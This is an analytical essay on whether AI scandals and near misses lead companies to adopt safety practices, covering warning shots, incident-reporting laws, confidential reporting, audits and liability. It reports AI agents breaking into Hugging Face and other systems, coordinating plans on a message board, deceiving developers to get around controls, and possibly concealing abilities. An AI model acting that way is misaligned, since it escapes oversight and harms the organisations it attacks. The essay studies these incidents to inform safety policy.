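Meta's decision on fact-checking is much better evidence of imitation. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, and he named X as the model. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. In September 2025, YouTube told Congress that it would let creators return if it had banned them under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. TikTok began testing notes written by users in April 2025 but kept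 its fact-checkers.

Politics had changed more than the evidence about harmful posts. Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023 and investigated whether officials had pressed platforms to censor conservatives. For these legislators, the scandal was that platforms had removed too much. Zuckerberg made his announcement 13 days before Trump's second inauguration and described the election as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. When reporters asked, Trump said Meta was "probably" responding to his threats against Zuckerberg.

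Advertisers had also lost some of their power. Many stopped advertising on Twitter after Musk's takeover, and in July 2023 he said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. But Musk could afford the loss, and in August 2024 X sued an advertisers' group that set standards for where brands should appear, accusing it of organising an illegal boycott. The group closed within days. In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger by the advertising company Omnicom on the condition that it not organise boycotts based on publishers' political views. Meta's advertising revenue kept growing that year.

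Platforms found it easier to ban Alex Jones when others were banning him too, and they also find it easier to relax their rules when others have done so. X had already faced two years of complaints by the time Meta relaxed its rules.

### Learning and then forgetting

A company can also drift away from a practice without any change in politics. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), a study of drug companies, the management scholars Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued that a serious error draws a company's attention to safety, at some cost to other goals such as innovation. As time passes without another error, attention returns to those goals and the lessons fade, until the next serious error restarts the cycle.

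An organization can forget an accident in this sense even if its staff remember it well, when they start losing arguments about budgets and deadlines that they would have won a year earlier. Precautions that prevent accidents also become harder to defend, because there are no new accidents to show why they are needed.

A practice copied after a competitor's scandal may be especially easy to forget. The company at fault has lawsuits, regulators' questions and employees who lived through the crisis to remind it, while its competitors may have only a memo. Madsen found that the caution prompted by mining accidents faded within about five years, even at the mines where the accidents happened.

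It is too early to know whether AI companies will forget the Hugging Face break-in. By early December 2026, fewer than 20 weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas press criticism of social media platforms continued to affect their policies for about 32 weeks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That expense will be an obvious one to cut if a year or two passes without another incident.

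### When revision is learning

Karnofsky argues that a weaker promise is not necessarily a retreat, and says the 2026 revision mainly fixed design flaws. In Karnofsky's view, the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. It led many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which Karnofsky doubts they would otherwise have done. The later goals were so far out of reach that they created pressure without a plan for meeting them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will probably go faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

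GovAI's researchers were critical of Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they preferred that it be honest about the limits of its commitments rather than make a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

One sign that a company is learning is that it tightens some rules as well as loosening others. Anthropic tightened one in April 2026, when it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, request outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. It has also met some of its new goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways to bypass its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic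 set this goal and judged the result itself, so finishing early is only modest evidence that the new approach works.

Companies have also slowed down without a promise that clearly required it. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters earlier that month, and a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the next market open after the announcement.

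OpenAI's pause that August is stronger evidence that a written framework can matter, although the break-in also contributed to the pause. In February Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards even during development.

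### What the lasting practices share

| Practice | Cost to the company | Legal backing | Can outsiders check it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Low | California and the EU | Yes, anyone can read them | Kept by most leading developers |
| Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons | Moderate | General duties in the EU | Partly, by trying to get past them | Kept since May 2025 |
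| Inspections of American nuclear plants | Substantial, but with savings from fewer shutdowns | A regulator in reserve | The regulator and insurers can, the public can't | Kept for more than 40 years |
| Meta's fact-checking in the United States | Low for a company of its size | None | Yes | Ended in 2025 |
| Pledges to pause AI development | Potentially very high | None | Only in part | Weakened by four developers |

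Low cost helps a practice last, but it isn't enough. Meta could easily afford its fact-checkers but dropped them in the United States when keeping them became a political liability. It kept the programme elsewhere, including in the EU, where the law requires large platforms to reduce the risks from their services. This suggests that the law helped to preserve the programme there, although Meta also faced less pressure in Europe from Trump's supporters.

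Outside checks can also help keep companies to the practices they adopt. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not make the average company cleaner while members graded themselves. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had to answer to inspectors and to each other. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring this of every frontier developer, which would also prevent competitors from gaining an advantage by refusing.

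Amodei also describes a commercial reason to keep a good practice. When new hires say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Competition for staff could preserve a practice long after the scandal that started it, but only if candidates can tell whether an employer still follows it.

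Legal backing also has a drawback, because a company can write a separate, weaker document to satisfy the law. Shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI published a separate document for California and the EU in May 2026, though OpenAI (2026) said its voluntary framework remained the foundation of its approach. Companies must follow the legal document, and violations in California carry fines of up to $1 million each. Anthropic takes in that much in about half an hour, based on Gallagher's figure of nearly $20 billion in annual revenue. The pledge to pause was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop it without changing the document the law covers.

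## Whether dangers from frontier AI give scandals time to work

American utilities founded their inspection institute nine months after Three Mile Island, and chemical companies took nearly five years after Bhopal to adopt a safety code. Bhopal was terrible, but it happened in one place and left other companies time to prevent the next accident. If someone designed a pathogen with a chatbot's help, it might cause a pandemic before other AI companies had time to improve their safeguards.

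A scandal can spread a safeguard against a danger only if all of the following are true.

1. An early event happens that the world can survive.
2. The event becomes public.
3. People can trace it to a company.
4. People understand correctly what went wrong.
5. A remedy exists at a cost that rivals will bear.

If an event had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each of the five conditions, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a longer list because it is about when an event would persuade society to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. It adds, for example, that the event must be sudden and surprise people.

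The table gives a rough judgement for four dangers.

| Danger | Survivable early event | Public | Traceable | Understood | Affordable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Possible, not assured | Only if police or the company reveal it | Very hard | Doubtful | Yes, for models that companies host |
| Cyberattacks | Frequent | Often | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |
| Loss of control inside companies | Yes, so far | Mostly up to the company | Yes, with the company's records | Disputed | Partly |
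| AI that speeds up AI research | Perhaps no distinct event | Only through company figures | Yes | Disputed | Not for one company alone |

### Biological weapons

The most useful warning would be a failed attempt, where police arrest someone before the pathogen works and find the AI conversations that helped with it. But a company that spots such a user can close the account without telling anyone. If the first sign is an outbreak, that outbreak may itself be the catastrophe.

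Tracing an outbreak to a chatbot would be extremely difficult. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from or where the 1918 influenza began, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a pathogen made with AI might look no different from a natural one. Records held by the chatbot's developer could help, but the developer may have deleted them or prefer to hide them. The culprit could also spread the work across several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that leaves no records with any company.

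A huge shock doesn't guarantee a good response either. The same post puts COVID-19's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and notes how little societies have since done to stockpile protective equipment or monitor waste water for new diseases. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, which argues for halting frontier AI, adds that research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them continued largely unrestricted, even though nobody could rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic.

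Biological weapons meet the condition of an available remedy better than they meet the others. Anthropic and some competitors already screen out dangerous requests, mainly because of what they found in their own tests. It is fortunate that this safeguard spread without a scandal, since a scandal would be an unreliable way to spread it. The screens don't protect models that anyone can download and modify.

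### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks come closest to meeting all five conditions, because most do limited damage and the victims often notice. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop supplying fuel across the southeastern United States. Drivers queued for petrol, the White House stepped in, and the company paid a $4.4 million ransom. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. If disruption to daily life is what alarms people, companies may guard against the attacks that cause the most inconvenience and neglect more dangerous ones.

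Investigators can sometimes identify the AI involved. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to run most of a hacking operation autonomously. When attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they rewrote code revealed that they were using AI agents. But AI's involvement in a July 2026 disruption at water utilities in Minnesota was unconfirmed.

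As attacks become more frequent, each one also shocks people less. A company can respond that defenders need powerful AI too, as Anthropic did after the 2025 operation. That may well be right, but it encourages companies to sell defensive tools and gives them less reason to hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI did limit the release of their best hacking models in spring 2026, but that precaution works only until a comparable model is free to download.

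### Loss of control inside companies

Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. The first serious loss of control is therefore likely to happen where outsiders can't see it.

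The attack on Hugging Face became public partly because Hugging Face was alert. At least eight other break-ins, by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, stayed out of the news until after OpenAI's disclosure. If agents misbehave only on their developer's own computers, no outside victim can raise the alarm.

Such an event is harder to understand than a mechanical failure. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven crews NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI developers can't trace a model's bad behaviour to a specific fault in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic first called its own break-ins closer to an operational failure and later reversed that view,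 which shows how easily a company can misread even a well-recorded event.

Rivals can afford stronger isolation and monitoring, though OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing costs. Neither fixes the underlying problem, and both may work least well against the most capable models, which would leave fewer traces than the agents that discussed their plans on a message board.

### AI that speeds up AI research

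*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the most extreme case as "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and development. This could produce an "intelligence explosion" as each system builds a better successor.

This danger may never produce an event that anyone would call a scandal. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Nobody was hurt, and the figure probably impressed as many customers as it worried. Another LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, adds that people could pass a point of no return without noticing.

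Slowing down is the obvious remedy, but also the one rivals are least willing to adopt alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40 percent and reported fears that a slowdown in the United States alone would give China the lead.

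### A simple model of the timing

Suppose near misses happen *a* times a year and each becomes public with chance *p*. Public warnings then arrive at a rate of *ap* a year. Catastrophes arrive at a rate of *c* a year, and companies need *T* years after a public warning to adopt the safeguard. The chance that the safeguard is in place before the first catastrophe is:

*ap* / (*ap* + *c*) × e^(−*cT*)

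The fraction is the chance that a public warning comes before a catastrophe. The second part is the chance that no catastrophe happens while companies are still adopting the safeguard.

In an invented example, near misses happen twice a year, a catastrophe happens once in 20 years on average (*c* = 0.05), and companies take one year to adopt a norm after a public warning. If 30 percent of near misses become public, warnings are 12 times as frequent as catastrophes, so a warning comes first 12 times out of 13. The chance of then getting through the adoption year without a catastrophe is about 95 percent, so the overall chance that companies adopt the norm in time is 88 percent. If only 5 percent of near misses become public, warnings are just twice as frequent as catastrophes, and the overall chance falls to 63 percent. The average wait for a public warning also grows from 20 months to 10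 years.

| Assumption | 30% of near misses become public | 5% become public |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 88% | 63% |
| Adoption takes five years | 72% | 52% |
| People understand only one public warning in four | 71% | 32% |
| Catastrophes are four times as frequent | 61% | 27% |
| Near misses and catastrophes are both ten times as frequent | 56% | 40% |

When few near misses become public, publicizing more of them helps much more than faster adoption. Halving the adoption time raises the chance by two percentage points from a baseline of 63 percent, while doubling the share of near misses that become public raises it by 13 points.

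The last row shows what faster AI research could do. If everything about AI happened ten times as fast, warnings would come before catastrophes just as often, but managers, engineers and legislators would still need a year to respond, and they would face ten times as much danger during that year.

The model rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- **Constant rates.** The danger probably grows as models improve. This could help at first, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still cause a scandal, but a later catastrophe may come in a form that the early warnings never suggested. Publicity varies too. Hardly any break-ins by AI models became public before July 2026, and many did in the months afterwards.
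- **One warning is enough.** If companies needed three public warnings before they acted, the original figures would fall from 88 and 63 percent to 75 and 28 percent.
- **The safeguard works, and companies keep it.** The result is the chance that a safeguard is in place, which is higher than the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the safeguard sometimes fails.
- **Companies don't act without a warning.** This is too pessimistic for biological weapons, where companies acted on their own test results.

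The percentages mean little, since nobody knows the true values. The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because it separates those that make warnings more public from those that make companies respond faster.

### The argument over warning shots

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster that alarms people enough to prevent a larger one. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main reason to expect warning shots to help. Governments are often reactive by design and find it hard to justify rules against abstract, unlikely dangers. After a concrete incident, advocates can ask governments to respond to a failure that everyone has seen, and measures such as a pause or mandatory oversight become easier to discuss.

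Critics reply that people may not understand what an event shows. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore argues that people recognise a warning only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean. A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug because nothing very bad has happened yet.

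Another objection is that a clear disaster would probably come from a fairly weak system, so people would draw the wrong lesson from it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence. On this view, a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a second chance.

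A warning could even speed up the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of competition to build advanced AI, predicts that a warning shot will have no decisive effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. It can make them hurry, depending on what they believe about their own prospects and their rivals'. For instance, a developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals might treat a rival's accident as a reason to build advanced AI first.

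The summer of 2026 offers some evidence on both sides. *If Anyone Builds It* wrongly predicted in August 2025 that it wouldn't be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure of the hack, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy told Fortune that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit" (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In August, OpenAI asked California to extend Senate Bill 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

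The event changed opinion even though it killed nobody, which supports *Warning shots*, an August 2026 post arguing that society doesn't need a deadly disaster before it acts. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before the first detonation. But the companies' response fits the critics' view better. They improved their testing quickly because doing so was fairly cheap and plainly related to the break-ins. By December, they had done little about the larger question of how fast to build more capable systems, beyond partial pauses and an accord without enforcement.

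Warning shots seem most useful for fixing the faults they reveal. Relying on them for the gravest dangers means assuming that those dangers will first appear in a milder form with the same cause, and the critics give good reasons to doubt that.

### Whether candour costs companies too much

A scandal can also reduce the number of future warnings. If candid companies face lawsuits and hostile headlines and secretive ones don't, other companies may learn to say nothing. Arnold and Llerena expect this problem to last as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary.

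There are already signs that companies attract scrutiny by disclosing their problems. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published most about their break-ins. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. California sued OpenAI the next month. Critics of the industry also take many of their examples of deceptive models from research that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish.

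These facts don't prove that officials punish candour itself, because OpenAI's attack was the most serious incident and would have attracted the most attention anyway. The companies also hadn't fallen silent by the autumn. Anthropic promised to report incidents more often, while Google's seven weeks of silence ended with a newspaper story.

Suppose disclosing a near miss would cost a company $40 million in lost business and legal fees, while staying silent would cost it $200 million if somebody found out. Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If the company then sees a rival suffer for disclosing and doubles its own estimate of the cost of disclosure, silence becomes cheaper at any chance below 40 percent.

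California's maximum fine for failing to report, $1 million per violation, would hardly change this calculation. The fine would have to be $200 million to bring the break-even chance back to 20 percent. It may be more practical to lower the cost of disclosure or make discovery more likely.

### Duties to report incidents

A law can require companies to report events they would rather hide. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required such reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and China's rules mainly concern unlawful content. Late that year, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

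| Rules | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

The California deadlines come from the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and New York's from Foxxelabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

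The deadlines are short, but they apply only to reportable events. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may therefore have to know how dangerous an incident was before it must report it, although reports are supposed to help officials find that out.

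California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, its first major test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI's proposed amendment would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include an attack like this one, but not an escape that stayed on the developer's own computers.

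Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and that the Act covered it, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a later incident, known as "RubyGems", that OpenAI did not formally report, although the AI Office knew about it. The Act doesn't say exactly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

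Even a perfect duty to report wouldn't necessarily warn competitors. From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed. Removing the names protects companies that report, but a rival could wait many months to learn of an incident and might get too little detail to use. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to pass urgent information to vulnerable companies sooner.

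California also has one duty that doesn't depend on an incident. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because this duty applies even when no one has been harmed, it is one of the few measures that could reveal AI's growing role in AI research. But it relies on companies to assess themselves honestly, and a company can report less by assessing less.

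### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has a different way of learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

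The American aviation regulator responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976.

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic reports a mistake or hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.
2. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details.
3. They alert the authorities to urgent hazards and publish the lessons for everyone.
4. The regulator normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

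People have since filed more than two million reports. The system clearly persuades people to report mistakes they could have hidden, but the number of crashes it prevented is hard to estimate because aircraft, training and crash investigations improved over the same period.

For AI, a system like this could meet the second condition without a scandal. In the model's terms, it would raise the share of near misses that other companies hear about and lower the penalty for candour. It would be much less useful for creating public pressure, because it deliberately hides who made each mistake, so companies would have to want to learn.

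The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange already does some of this for six developers. The Forum prefers the exchange to a very broad duty to report, which it warns would produce so many reports that officials could miss the important ones. Unlike NASA, the Forum belongs to the companies whose mistakes it handles. An independent body could include xAI and smaller developers and take reports directly from engineers.

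Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report might identify its source. The reporting system also could not help with incidents that nobody noticed.

### Outside audits

Auditors can find what a company overlooked or chose not to mention. METR and Redwood Research showed that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident from a company's records, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in by preparing for such an inquiry. But the reviewers needed the companies' permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May.

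Compulsory audits would remove that dependence. Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, though no one can know whether an auditor would have spotted the agents' message board before the attack.

Audits are the most promising supplement for dangers inside companies, because they can take place before an accident. The record of the nuclear operators' institute shows that regular inspections can keep attention on safety for decades. But nuclear inspectors know a lot about what a safe reactor looks like, and nobody yet has an equivalent standard for a model that may conceal its abilities. Auditors also can't supervise everyone who downloads a model after its release.

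### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it could give rivals a reason to bear the cost of a remedy. That would meet a condition of the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which warning shots work only if they change the competitors' payoffs. Legislators have been reluctant to impose liability. Senate Bill 53 lost liability provisions before it became law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Ordinary lawsuits remain possible, and the cases over teenagers' deaths and Hugging Face will test how far they reach.

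The threat is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $100 million. It would refuse a safeguard that cost $500 million a year, even if the safeguard removed the whole risk.

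Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, because insurers can demand precautions before anything goes wrong, as they do at nuclear plants. American reactor owners belong to a pool that makes them share the cost of a serious accident. A similar pool would make AI developers, who already share a reputation, share the cost of one another's accidents too. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. They would also cap their payouts, leaving the public to bear the remaining losses from a catastrophe.

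Liability and insurance both depend on tracing harm to a company, so they would probably help least against biological weapons. They fit cyberattacks better, because victims can count their losses and investigators can sometimes identify the model. For AI that speeds up AI research, there may be no grounds to sue, since a company that leaves everyone less time to prepare hasn't yet injured anyone.
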